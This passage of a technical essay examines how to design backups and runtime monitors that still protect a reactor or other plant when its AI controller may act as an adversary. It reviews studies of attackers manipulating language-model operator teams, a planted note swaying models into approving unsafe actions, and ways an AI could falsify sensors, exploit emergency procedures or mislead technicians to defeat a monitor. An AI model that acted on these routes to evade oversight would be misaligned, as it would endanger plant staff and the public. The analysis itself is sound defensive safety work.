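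*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of checking language models' advice for chemical plants, with examples for a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. It distinguishes an AI that only advises, one that proposes limited actions for human approval, and one that may act within fixed boundaries. Under its rules, an AI cannot extend its authority by claiming that a situation requires it, and a proposal cannot offset a failed safety check by doing well elsewhere. The paper states that no score on its test amounts to permission to deploy an autonomous controller.

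### Language models in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody tries to mislead language models that are operating a simplified nuclear plant. The plant was described in text and had six critical safety functions. Five copies of one model filled the roles of a control-room team, including a senior operator and a safety adviser. The attacker could send messages as an outsider, a supposed manager or a supplier, or through another AI that the team might consult. Each attack lasted up to ten messages, and the attacker saw part of the effect of each message before sending the next. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a safety function, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of what the models wrote.

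The researchers then replayed 149 recorded attacks against teams built from four different models. Between 8.7 and 12.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty attacks defeated at least one team, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues describe the failures as nearly disjoint and suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, might protect better than any one model.

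Their counts support a more modest conclusion, that the models' failures overlapped about as much as independent failures would, or slightly more. Thirteen attacks defeated more than one team. If the four teams had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number would have been about nine, and the expected number that defeated all four far below one. The result is better than what Knight and Leveson found for separately written programs, but it doesn't show that one model tends to be strong where another is weak.

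Recorded attacks may also understate the danger. In another part of the experiment, the attacking program generated new messages for each of two models, with success rates of 23.7 and 37.5 per cent. Replayed attacks on the same two models succeeded in only 11.4 and 8.7 per cent of sessions. The comparison is rough because the sets of attacks differed in other ways, but one would expect an attacker that adapts to its target to succeed more often.

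Adding an AI adviser had opposite effects on different models. In one setting with every other safeguard on, the adviser reduced successful attacks on the GPT-5.4-mini team from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent, but increased them on the Claude Haiku 4.5 team from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. The Claude adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority, while the GPT adviser vetoed the same requests. Lee and colleagues caution that the largest differences come from a single setting and need repeating. Still, a plant should not count an AI adviser as a separate channel merely because it has a separate role.

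The attackers in these tests were outsiders, and the AI operators were their targets. The results indicate how easily someone could turn an AI operator into an unwitting insider. They do not show what an AI would do if it were the adversary, or whether a real shutdown system would stop it. The simulator is also too simple to represent reactor physics.

### Should engineers treat the AI as an adversary?

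One argument for treating the AI as an adversary is that someone else may turn it against the plant. Messages from outsiders did this to the language models in NRT-Bench. In Xia's tests on a simulated electricity network, language models usually checked the evidence for themselves, but a planted note led them to approve unsafe actions.

But both experiments used general-purpose language models, which makes them weak evidence about a program that only holds a reactor's power steady.

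Skeptics can reply that plant controllers are narrow. The controller in the PUR-1 experiment adjusted power with one auxiliary rod and had no evident way to read a maintenance schedule or email a technician. Faulty requirements and maintenance errors already cause many common-cause failures, and an AI trained on incomplete data will probably make mistakes far more often than it works against its operators. Precautions against an unlikely adversary can also add complexity and needless trips, which have their own risks.

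That may be right about frequency, but it doesn't settle which danger is greater. Suppose the AI's ordinary errors cause one demand every ten years, and the backup fails on one demand in 1,000. Errors then defeat the backup once in 10,000 years on average. An AI that acts as an adversary might defeat the same backup every time. If the chance of such an attack is more than 1 in 10,000 per year, attacks contribute more risk than errors do, even if errors are several hundred times as common. If engineers can ensure that the backup fails at most 1 time in 100 even under attack, the threshold rises to 1 in 100 per year.

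Nobody knows the true probability, and for a simple controller it may be well below either threshold. But the calculation shows that engineers need to know both how often an AI misbehaves on purpose and how badly the backup would perform if the AI did.

Xia gives another reason to prepare for both. A malicious change to a network's records can look exactly like an accidental one, so a safety check has to handle either without telling them apart. A check that withstands deliberate corruption will often catch accidental errors too, but one tuned to common mistakes may miss an error designed to get past it.

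The precautions can still depend on what the AI can do. For a controller that receives a few readings and moves one rod, engineers can assume the worst sequence of rod movements and check that the backup copes with it. The more likely adversary is then an intruder who takes over the controller and may also have access to other parts of the plant. For a general-purpose AI that controls the process, reads the manuals and plans maintenance, engineers have to consider every route described above. If a plant later lets the simple controller schedule tests of the backup, engineers need to reassess the backup, even though its wiring hasn't changed.

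## How can a backup judge the plant if the AI can corrupt its measurements?

False measurements are a particular problem for a runtime monitor, which has to determine when to take control away from the AI. Such monitors are an obvious choice for an AI because engineers already use them with controllers they cannot fully verify. But the usual proof that a monitor keeps the plant safe assumes that its measurements give the plant's true state.

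### How a runtime monitor works

The standard design, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts. An untrusted controller, here the AI, runs the plant from day to day. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, can keep the plant safe but may run it less well. The monitor decides which of them is in control. In each control cycle:

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as closing a valve.
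2. The monitor reads the plant's state and works out where the command could lead.
3. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe afterwards, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over.

Step 3 looks ahead because the fallback must take over while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this worked. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter, which went into a dive. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the untrusted controller. But if the system's data had placed the aircraft 3,000 feet too high, the same switching rule would have acted too late.

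The mathematical guarantee depends on true data in the same way. In Hobbs and colleagues' formulation, the monitor is a function M:

u = M(x, v)

Here x is the state of the plant, v is the command the AI requests, and u is the command the plant receives. The formula has no term for a sensor. If a false reading replaces x with another state x′, the monitor calculates M(x′, v), which may suit a plant in state x′ but not the real plant.

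Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger guarantee in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control). The plant stays safe whatever either controller does, even if the fallback is wrong. The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and found safe, and uses it whenever the controllers offer nothing better. But this proof also assumes that the monitor has access to the plant's true state, and the check relies on an accurate model of the plant.

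Al-Eryani notes that some earlier work accounts for a monitor's random errors by calculating the risk from how often they occur. That doesn't help against an adversary, who can cause an error when it will do the most harm.

Sharing a sensor between the AI and the monitor can be acceptable if the AI cannot change the readings the monitor receives. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a Simplex system built to protect a machine from malware like Stuxnet. The prototype balances a rod on a moving cart. One interface collects the sensor readings and writes separate copies for the main computer and for the monitor, which runs on its own trusted hardware, so malware in the main computer cannot change the monitor's copy. A false signal that enters before the interface, at the sensor or in its wiring, would still mislead both.

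Mohan and colleagues also used the trusted hardware to time the controller's program, which let it detect added code that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. Timing would be less useful against an AI whose training made it misbehave, because no one would have added any code. They assume that only authorised engineers can reach the trusted hardware, but an AI that advises those engineers on maintenance might reach it through them.

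### How many false gauges can a backup tolerate?

Suppose three gauges measure the temperature of a reactor's coolant, and the reactor must trip at 330°C. They read 300, 300 and 350. If at most one gauge is wrong, the true temperature must be 300, because a true temperature of 350 would make two gauges wrong.

If one of the gauges that read 300 is removed, the remaining two read 300 and 350, and either could be false. A faster computer or a better program would not help, because the two readings are equally consistent with a safe reactor and a dangerous one.

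The general rule is that n gauges of one quantity, of which up to q may be false, always reveal the truth only if:

n ≥ 2q + 1

With that many gauges, at least q + 1 are truthful, so they always outnumber the false ones. With only 2q gauges, the adversary can make half of them agree on a false value, and the backup cannot tell which half to believe. (This ignores the small random errors that real gauges make.)

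The rule depends on the engineers' estimate of q. If the AI can falsify two of the three gauges and they read 300, 300 and 350, the two matching readings may be false and the reactor may be at 350. If the AI can falsify every gauge, adding more of the same kind does not help.

A backup doesn't always need to know the exact temperature. Suppose it trips when at least k of the n gauges read above the limit. Two conditions ensure that q false gauges can neither block a necessary trip nor cause a needless one:

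- n − q ≥ k, so that the truthful gauges can trip the reactor by themselves.
- k ≥ q + 1, so that the false gauges cannot.

Together they give n ≥ 2q + 1 again, so the limit applies to a backup that must avoid both errors. A backup that trips when any single gauge reads high stays safe as long as one gauge is accurate, but an inaccurate gauge can trip it needlessly.

If engineers know which gauge to believe, they don't need to count how many gauges agree. If the backup's gauges read 300, 300 and 350, and engineers know that the adversary cannot reach the one reading 350, then the temperature is 350. It would still be 350 if 99 other gauges read 300. The 350 reading is a trusted measurement, meaning one that the adversary is assumed to be unable to falsify.

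Even a trusted gauge, one the adversary cannot reach, can break by accident. If the backup relies on only one, that failure could hide a real emergency. Engineers therefore still need redundancy among the trusted gauges. Three of them with two-out-of-three voting protect against one such failure.

### When the backup can watch the plant over time

Most plants have sensors for several different quantities, and a backup can compare readings taken at different times. A series of readings can reveal a quantity that a single one does not. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out how many false sensors a backup can then tolerate, in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*. They describe the plant with two equations:

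x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The list x(t) gives the plant's state at time t, such as its temperatures and pressures. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one reading to the next, and C describes what the sensors should read in each state. The list e(t) shows how much the adversary has changed each reading, which is zero for every uncorrupted sensor. Including known commands to the plant in the model doesn't change the result.

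Take any two different states that the plant might start in, and call the difference between them z. The backup can always find the true state from T sets of readings, despite q false sensors, if and only if:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q, for every z other than zero

Here supp means the set of sensors whose readings would differ, ∪ combines these sets, and the vertical bars count the sensors in the combined set. For any two possible states, more than 2q sensors must each differ at least once during the T readings. If the sensors all measure one quantity, every sensor differs, and the condition becomes n > 2q, as before.

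A water tank shows how a second set of readings can help the backup tolerate a false sensor. The tank has three level gauges and two meters that measure how fast the water is rising, and the rate stays constant during the readings. In the first set, two states with the same level but different rates differ only on the two rate meters, so the backup cannot tolerate even one false sensor. By the second set, the faster-rising water is higher, so the level gauges differ too. States that differ only in level still differ on just the three level gauges. Any two different states now differ on at least three sensors, up from two, so the backup can tolerate one false sensor.

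That is still worse than five gauges of one quantity, which can tolerate two false ones. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems with five sensors can tolerate two false ones, but the exceptions are systems whose matrices have special structure. The tank is one of them, because its rate meters give no information about the level. In real plants, many sensors respond to only a few of the quantities that matter, so engineers have to check their own plant. The direct check can require testing every combination of sensors, about a trillion for a plant with 40.

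Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) give an equivalent test in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. If any 2q sensors are removed, the rest must still be enough to determine the state, a property called 2q-sparse observability. The tank passes for q = 1 because removing any two sensors leaves at least one level gauge, and two readings from that gauge are enough to calculate both the level and the rate.

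Fawzi and colleagues assume that the adversary controls the same set of sensors throughout, because gaining control of another sensor usually takes much longer than collecting the readings. q should therefore count every sensor an AI can reach, even if the AI falsifies only one at a time.

The AI also sends commands to the plant, and it may not report them truthfully. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that recovering the state then requires a stricter condition. If the adversary can corrupt s sensors and r of the plant's inputs, the sensors left after removing any 2s must determine the state even when 2r of the inputs are unknown. In the tank, if the AI secretly opens an inlet valve, the rate changes, but the level gauges don't show this until the next reading. Until then, the backup has to rely on its two rate meters.

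### Two histories with the same readings

These results concern whether a backup can find the plant's state. In a preprint from the company NeuroBazar, Al-Eryani asks what happens to a runtime monitor when it can't find that state. The paper models phone networks in which an AI balances the traffic between cells. An adversary can falsify the measurements from handsets but cannot reach the counters inside the base stations, which supply the other measurements.

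The main theorem shows that a monitor that leaves the AI in control while the network operates normally can guarantee safety against q false measurement channels (single measurement paths) if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes that measurements contain no random noise, that the monitor switches instantly, and that the AI can steer the network into the states that the false readings hide.

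To show why the condition is necessary, Al-Eryani constructs an attack on a ring of six radio cells with eight measurement channels. This network can tolerate only one false channel, and the attacker controls two. The AI pushes the network towards an overload that would show on just four of the eight channels, and the attacker falsifies two of those four. The readings now fit two histories:

- The network is heading for overload, and the attacker's two channels are false.
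- The network is operating normally, and the other two channels are false.

A monitor receives the same readings whether the network is normal or overloaded, so if it leaves a normal network alone, it must also leave an overloaded one alone. The two gauges reading 300 and 350 pose the same problem, except that here the ambiguity lasts as long as the attack.

In the simulation, a load of 1 counted as an overload. A monitor that accepted the explanation of the readings that favoured the attacker never intervened, and the load reached 52.9. Al-Eryani also tried a monitor that calculated every state consistent with the readings and switched to the fallback if any was too close to the limit. It intervened in time and kept the load below 0.6.

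This more cautious monitor never misses a real overload in the noise-free model, however many false channels it was designed to tolerate. But it sometimes intervenes needlessly, like a reactor that trips when any one gauge reads high.

Random noise increases the price. For the cautious monitor to avoid needless interventions while the plant operates normally, Al-Eryani shows that:

γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

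Here v is the largest possible noise, τ is the trip point, and τ₀ is the highest level allowed in normal operation. The number γ measures how strongly the sensors still respond to a change in the quantity that matters once any 2q of them are removed. For three pressure gauges, one of which may be false, γ is 1. If noise can reach 2 bar, the readings can leave up to 4 bar of doubt about the true pressure, so the trip point must be at least 4 bar above the highest normal pressure.

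Trusted measurements made the biggest difference, but only when they were enough on their own to determine the load in all six cells. With six handset channels and three trusted counters, the network could tolerate any two false channels if engineers did not use the fact that the counters were out of the adversary's reach. When they did, it could tolerate false data on all six handset channels, because the monitor could work out every load from the counters alone. Two counters were not enough to do this, and with those the network could still tolerate only one false channel.

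It only needs to be complete for the quantities that safety depends on. When Al-Eryani defined overload by the total load instead of the load in each cell, the original eight-channel network could tolerate three false channels instead of one. In chain-shaped networks, the same change made no difference.

A monitor that reads only messages from AI agents cannot tolerate any false channels, because it has no measurement beyond the adversary's reach. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that trusts agents more when their reports agree. Five agents honestly reported what the false data implied, and no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 while the load rose to 35.1. When one agent was wrong, its score dropped from 1 to 0.02. Such a monitor can catch one faulty agent, but not a group that all read the same false data.

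The logic of the two histories is easy to check and does not depend on radio. The numbers come mostly from one small simulated network with simplified behaviour, and Al-Eryani says they should not be generalised. The attack also requires very accurate knowledge of the network. With a 1 per cent error in the attacker's model, the attack's traces became detectable in 92 per cent of trials. An AI that has run a plant for years might have a model that accurate, but an outside attacker probably would not.

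A controller with few ways to act on the plant may be unable to carry out the attack. When Al-Eryani gave the controller only one or two ways to act on the six cells, it could not steer the network into the hidden states. This offers some reassurance about an AI that moves a single control rod.

Errors in the engineers' own model are more worrying. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from recorded data, an error of about 0.1 per cent made the network appear to tolerate three false channels, when it could really tolerate only one. The extra tolerance relied on differences between readings so small that ordinary noise would hide them. Engineers should therefore require differences that are large compared with the noise, not merely nonzero.

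### What happens when the checker shares the AI's evidence

Xia tested how much protection a checker provides when it relies on shared evidence, meaning measurements or records that the controller also uses. The experiment simulated a local electricity network with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. It used 1,654 requests to let some of the solar installations send more power into the network, which raises its voltage. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5 per cent above its normal value. All the requests would have brought the voltage close to that limit, so small errors mattered.

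The ordinary checker estimated the state of the network, tested the data for corruption, and used a computer model to predict the voltage after the change. Much of its data came from the solar installations through their makers' online services. In the attack, an adversary controlled all of that data and changed it just enough to make the network's voltage look lower. In the typical case, no reported voltage changed by more than about half a per cent, and the tests for corruption usually found nothing.

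Xia's alternative read up to four smart meters that the adversary could not reach, located where the voltage would rise most. It added the predicted rise to each meter's reading and rejected the request if any total exceeded the limit. Otherwise, it made part of the requested change as a trial and checked that the voltage responded as predicted.

| Checker | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
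|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | 95% | 3% |
| Shared evidence, with the limit 0.5% lower | 71% | 51% |
| Shared evidence, with the limit 1% lower | 22% | 100% |
| Re-reads the corrupted source | 94% | 3% |
| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Calculates the new voltage from independent meters, with a trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

Re-reading the corrupted source hardly helped, because the adversary could give the same false answer twice. Judging the same evidence more strictly also worked poorly, because a check strict enough to stop most of the unsafe requests also stopped every safe one. The independent check rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, which is a real drawback too, but most of those requests were very close to the limit. Xia expects few such rejections further from the limit.

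How the checker used the independent meters mattered almost as much as having them. Comparing them with the estimate failed more than half the time, because the adversary could keep the false part of the estimate small and local. Xia also fed the meter readings into the estimate. That method approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check, when both were set to reject about the same share of safe requests. The estimate blended four true readings with many false ones, and the true readings typically corrected only about a sixth of the error. A trusted measurement should therefore be able to override the others rather than just be blended with them.

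Xia then designed attacks for each checker. These first exposed a gap in the independent check, which still relied on the solar installations' own reports of their output to predict the voltage rise. Suppose a 100-kilowatt installation is producing 20 kilowatts and asks to produce 80 more. If it falsely reports that it is already producing 95, the model predicts an increase of only 5 kilowatts, because the installation cannot produce more than 100. False reports like this got 87 per cent of unsafe requests past the independent check.

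Xia closed the gap by starting the calculation from the operator's output limits, which the adversary could not change. The adapted attacks then got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the independent check, compared with 78 per cent past the checker that used meter readings in its estimate. The 3.1 per cent figure is for an attack designed to fool a different checker, so 20 per cent is a better guide to what a determined adversary could do. Even that may be too low, because the simulated attacker chose from only 18 prepared attacks per request.

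Letting the attacker see the meter readings raised the figure only from 20 to 23 per cent. This suggests that whether the agent can alter the evidence matters more than whether it can see it, although Xia concludes that a checker needs to "see something the agent cannot". A trusted gauge may be nearly as useful even if an AI can read it.

The adversary could not reach the independent meters, but the meters were less independent of ordinary mistakes. The network has three electrical phases, and the records sometimes listed an installation under the wrong one. The meters' labels came from the same records, so one bad record could mislead the checker in two ways. With such errors and no adversary, the independent check approved 12 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 42 per cent for the check that used shared evidence.

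### Language models that checked for themselves

Xia also had language models act as the controller and decide on the requests. Xia predicted that without an enforced checker they would fail as the ordinary checker had, because their tools included the same corrupted estimate. The results did not support this prediction. A simple program that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. Three Claude models could also read the independent meters and usually did. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation.

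This is evidence that a capable AI may notice corrupted data if it has something to compare them with, but it doesn't justify letting the AI decide whether to check. The planted note claiming that verification was unnecessary swayed two of the three models, which together approved three unsafe requests. Enforcing the independent check after the models gave approval would have blocked all three requests.

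In another trial, Xia offered two of the models the independent checker as a tool. Both cooperated, using it in at least 93 per cent of cases, and making it compulsory for these cooperative models did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations were due to errors in the checker.

However, these models were the attack's targets and did not themselves aim to cause harm. A script that never called the checker is a closer substitute for an adversarial AI. The script caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when checking was compulsory, because the system then refused to carry out anything the script proposed. This is the relevant comparison for a backup, because engineers cannot count on an adversary to use a safety check it can skip.

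The study's only author designed the simulated network, the checkers, the attacks and the language models' tools. The study covers one simulated network at fixed moments, one family of language models, and at most 50 situations for each condition in the main trials with those models. The large differences between checkers are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, and other researchers still need to repeat the experiment.

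### What carries over to a reactor

In a reactor, as in a phone network, a backup that relies on readings cannot tell a safe state from a dangerous one if both produce the same readings. The 2q rule, which gives the exact condition, is harder to apply to a reactor. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the rule to one class of nonlinear systems, in which effects need not be proportional to causes, but engineers would have to show that their reactor model belongs to that class. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that the rule guarantees an exact answer only when there is no noise, and every reactor sensor has some noise.

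None of the percentages from the electricity network apply to a reactor. According to Xia, reading the smart meters takes minutes, whereas a reactor may need to trip within seconds. A reactor's backup also watches the plant continuously instead of approving requests one by one, and it cannot make a small trial change before an emergency shutdown. A needless trip stops the whole reactor, whereas wrongly rejecting a request loses some solar power.

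In other ways, the reactor's problem is easier. The control rods are a powerful fallback, and engineers can wire dedicated sensors to the backup. The backup also needs only the quantities that determine whether to trip, but some of these are hard to measure directly. One is the margin between conditions at the fuel's surface and a dangerous form of boiling, which engineers calculate from the reactor's power and the coolant's pressure, temperature and flow. A trusted pressure gauge is not enough to determine this margin if the AI can falsify the other three measurements, so the backup needs trusted measurements of all four, or a simpler limit that is safe without them.

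The American rule that lets a backup share a sensor with the main trip system is a problem here only if the AI can alter that sensor's readings. To find out whether it can, engineers have to trace everything that determines what the backup reads, including the wiring, the calibration and the records behind it. They also have to allow for an AI that changes the plant itself so that the same reading corresponds to a different value of the real quantity.

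If technicians recalibrate all four pressure gauges on the AI's advice, as in the earlier example, q is 4 and no voting rule can recover the true pressure. Technicians could instead calibrate three of the gauges against a reference instrument that the AI has no part in maintaining. If the AI has no other way to corrupt those three, the backup can vote using only their readings. It would withstand any falsification of the fourth gauge and an accidental failure of one of the three.

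## Which kinds of backup pass the test, and what does passing cost?

Keeping three pressure gauges away from an AI protects a backup only if the AI has no other way to reach the backup. Engineers therefore have to examine everything the backup depends on, including its power, its maintenance and the people who use it. The proposed procedure below combines the criterion with published methods of attack analysis.

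### From a named adversary to a list of gaps

1. Name the hazard, the adversary and any likely accomplices.
2. List what the adversary can read, what it can change, and what it could learn over time.
3. Follow every path from those things to the backup, through data, power, people, tools and the plant itself.
4. Repeat the search for each state the plant can be in, including tests, maintenance and emergencies.
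5. Record each path that remains open, and the accidental faults that the backup still shares with the primary channel.

Suppose an AI runs a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. If the coolant pumps stop at full power, the fuel overheats within minutes unless something stops the chain reaction. The AI controls the pumps, the control rods and the turbine valves. It also reads the plant's ordinary sensors, writes the operators' displays, plans maintenance and advises technicians on calibration. It has the manuals, but it cannot alter equipment that has no data connection or physically enter a room. Nobody on the staff knowingly helps it.

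Each kind of path in step 3 can lead to a backup in this plant. A data link may carry the backup's status to the AI. The AI may control the charger for the backup's battery. A technician may follow the AI's maintenance plan, or adjust the backup with a workstation that the AI can also use. The AI can also change the temperature and flow that the backup measures.

### How compromise spreads through inputs

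*Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule that makes step 3 more systematic. It represents a system as a network of sensors, controllers, actuators and operator displays, with arrows for the data and commands that pass between them. A sensor counts as compromised if the attacker controls enough of its copies. Any other component counts as compromised if the attacker controls enough of its copies, or enough of the components that send it data. "Enough" means at least half in an open attack, and all of them if the attack has to stay hidden. The engineer reapplies the rule until the list of compromised components stops growing.

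In the example plant, technicians calibrate four temperature sensors on the AI's advice. If the AI can mislead them about all four, the sensors are compromised. So are a hardwired trip that reads only those sensors and the switches that release the control rods when the trip signals them. The AI has not touched the trip or the switches, so an inspector who examined only their wiring would find nothing wrong.

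When applying the rule to a backup, engineers should replace "at least half" with the backup's own voting rule. With two-out-of-four voting, blocking a trip takes three false sensors, whereas causing a needless trip takes two.

Laszka and colleagues also model only the computerised part of a system. Engineers can add people and power supplies to the network as components, so that an operator who sees only the AI's displays counts as compromised. They can't add the plant in the same way, because the AI controls the real temperature and the rule would count every thermometer as compromised, even if its readings were accurate. For the plant, engineers have to ask the earlier question of whether the AI can create a dangerous state in which the backup fails to act in time.

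### When an emergency extends the adversary's reach

Step 4 is there because a plant's connections can change during an emergency. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Safety Graph* on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to test control methods. They combined an attack graph of the steps open to an intruder with fault trees, which show how one failure leads to another, and event trees, which show the safety responses that follow a fault. Their model had 32 faults, each followed by five or six responses. A planning program then searched for a sequence of steps from a foothold in the office network to a ruptured reactor.

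When the model left out the safety responses, the program found four attack steps that led to a pressure fault, but no sequence that ended in a rupture. When the researchers added the responses, it found one. After a pressure sensor failed, the operators followed the safety procedure and connected a normally offline engineering workstation to check the plant controller's program. This put the workstation within the intruder's reach. The intruder could then use it to load a program with a false pressure setting, and further faults led to the rupture.

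Skipping the check or isolating the workstation closed the path. Isolating the workstation is the better remedy because it lets the operators keep the check, which they need to find a corrupted program.

An AI that knows the emergency procedures could start such a sequence on purpose, for example by causing a minor fault so that the response connects a workstation, puts a trip into bypass or gives the AI extra permissions. A reviewer who examined the plant only in normal operation would record the workstation as offline and miss that the AI could cause it to be connected.

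Podder and colleagues replayed the planned steps on a test bench of virtual machines connected to the simulated plant, which is good evidence that the path worked there. A search that finds no path is weaker evidence of safety, because their modeled adversary uses only known vulnerabilities and the program can find only connections that people have described correctly in the model. Repeating the search takes little time once the model exists. It took 0.8 seconds for this plant and less than half an hour for the largest model they solved.

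### Six backups against one hazard

The table compares six possible backups for the sodium-cooled reactor, on the assumption that the second digital system uses the plant's ordinary sensors and its engineering workstation, which the AI can reach. Technicians calibrate and test the trip that has its own sensors without the AI's help. The passive feature is a core whose chain reaction slows by itself when the core gets hot.

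| Backup | What the AI can observe | What it can influence | What it can predict | Accidental faults still shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second digital system of a different make | Status data, test dates | Readings, through calibration; settings, through the workstation | The response to any reading, from the manual | Bad sensors, errors in the specification |
| Hardwired trip on shared sensors | Readings, test dates | Readings, but not the logic | The trip limit and any delay | Bad sensors, a wrong limit |
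| Hardwired trip with its own sensors | Real plant conditions; test dates, if they leak | Real plant conditions only | The trip limit and any delay | A wrong limit, fires or earthquakes that affect both systems |
| Operator with a manual switch and AI-run displays | Questions, actions and shift changes | Almost everything the operator sees | Likely reactions, from past shifts | Bad sensors, display failures |
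| Second AI as monitor | Messages and past decisions | The data and messages it reads | Likely mistakes, especially if both AIs use the same model | Bad sensors, gaps in similar training |
| Passive physical feature | Temperatures and flows | The conditions it needs, such as how fast the pumps slow down | The whole response, by calculation | Errors in the core's design, blocked coolant channels |

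The second digital system is the usual remedy for a programming error, and it helps that a different maker built it. It gives little protection against the AI, which can falsify its readings and may be able to change its settings. It would protect much better with its own sensors and a separate workstation, but the engineers would still have to show that the AI can't reach its software through any data link.

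Replacing software with hardwired logic removes one of those paths. A trip built from relays has no program to corrupt, but it still won't shut down an overheating core if every sensor reads low. Engineers can improve it without adding sensors by using the independent calibration described earlier.

The hardwired trip with its own sensors comes close to passing, even if the AI knows the exact trip limit. Engineers still have to prove that the trip detects every dangerous state in time, and stop the AI from exploiting the hours when technicians have part of the system out of service.

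Wiring the operator's switch directly to the rods ensures that the reactor will trip when someone presses it, but the AI can still mislead the operator by displaying normal readings while the core overheats. Unlike the automatic trip, the operator can respond to something the designers never considered, such as a strange noise or a telephone call from the turbine hall. A few gauges wired directly to the control room would make the operator's judgement far more useful.

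A second AI can watch thousands of signals and may detect a problem long before a simple trip would. But it usually depends on the same data as the first AI, and Al-Eryani showed that a monitor reading only AI agents' messages cannot tolerate even one false channel. Engineers can still use it as an extra alarm if they do not count it as an independent backup.

All of these backups except the passive feature work by dropping the control rods, so independent sensors and logic don't help if the rods jam. The passive feature is the most different from the others because it needs no rods, sensors, program or operator. Engineers have tested one on a real reactor.

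### The reactor that shut itself down

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small sodium-cooled power plant in Idaho that Argonne National Laboratory operated from 1964 to 1994. On 3 April 1986, its staff carried out two tests at full power. In the first, they stopped the flow of coolant through the core, and in the second, they stopped removing heat from the reactor. Planchon, Golden and colleagues report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (1987) that the reactor shut down both times without an automatic trip or operator action, and that the tests did not damage it.

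The shutdown depended mainly on thermal expansion. When the core heats up, its materials expand and more neutrons escape, so fewer remain to continue the chain reaction. The power falls until the heat produced roughly matches what the coolant can carry away.

In the loss-of-flow test, the staff cut the power to the main coolant pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. Sodium normally entered the core at 371°C and left it at 473°C. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that core temperatures rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell well below the peak. Sumner and Moisseytsev report in *Simulations of the EBR-II Tests SHRT-17 and SHRT-45R* that power was down to about 5 per cent in the second half of the test. By then, hot sodium rising through the core kept the coolant moving without the main pumps.

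Before the shutdown test, the engineers had predicted that the metal cladding around the hottest fuel could reach 802°C, after allowing for uncertainties. The usual limit for disturbances expected during a plant's life was 715°C, so they had heated fuel in furnaces and run a special fuel assembly in the reactor until it failed, to find out how long the fuel could withstand higher temperatures. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype* (Sackett, 1997) describes related tests in which an assembly ran at up to 800°C for about 42 minutes before a fuel pin failed. The temperatures measured near the top of the core during the shutdown test agreed well with the predictions.

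The loss-of-heat-sink test was milder. The staff stopped the secondary sodium loop, which normally carries heat from the reactor to the steam generators. The reactor had shut down by the time the sodium entering the core had warmed by about 42°C. The temperature at the top of the core never exceeded its normal value.

The size of that rise follows from changes in reactivity, which is measured in units called dollars and describes how far a core is from a steady chain reaction. As EBR-II's power fell from full to zero, the cooling fuel added about 0.30 dollars of reactivity. Each extra degree Celsius in the incoming sodium removed about 0.007 dollars. The sodium therefore had to warm by 0.30 ÷ 0.007, or about 43°C, to shut the reactor down.

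Planchon and colleagues explain that, for the loss-of-flow test, the staff bypassed the trips that would normally respond to a loss of flow, but installed a special high-temperature trip in case something went wrong. It was not needed. The team also worked up to the final tests through easier ones, and 15 of its 19 loss-of-flow tests without a trip started from less than full power. Later accounts can make the tests sound more daring than they were. Sumner and Moisseytsev, for example, write that the staff disabled the plant protection system for the loss-of-flow test.

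The results do not apply to every reactor. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and therefore stays relatively cool at full power. Most power reactors use oxide fuel, which runs much hotter. As oxide fuel cools, it pushes the reaction back up more strongly, so the core has to reach a higher temperature before it shuts down. The tests also covered only failures of cooling, so they did not show that EBR-II could survive a controller that deliberately raised its power.

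### What a controller could still undo

A controller can't change the laws of thermal expansion, but it may be able to change the conditions that determine whether expansion is enough, such as how gradually the coolant stops. The table gives three of the engineers' predictions for a loss of flow from full power, each with the secondary pump tripped.

| Time for the main pumps to stop | Predicted peak temperature of the hottest cladding |
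|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 604°C |
| 300 seconds | 672°C |
| 95 seconds | 802°C |

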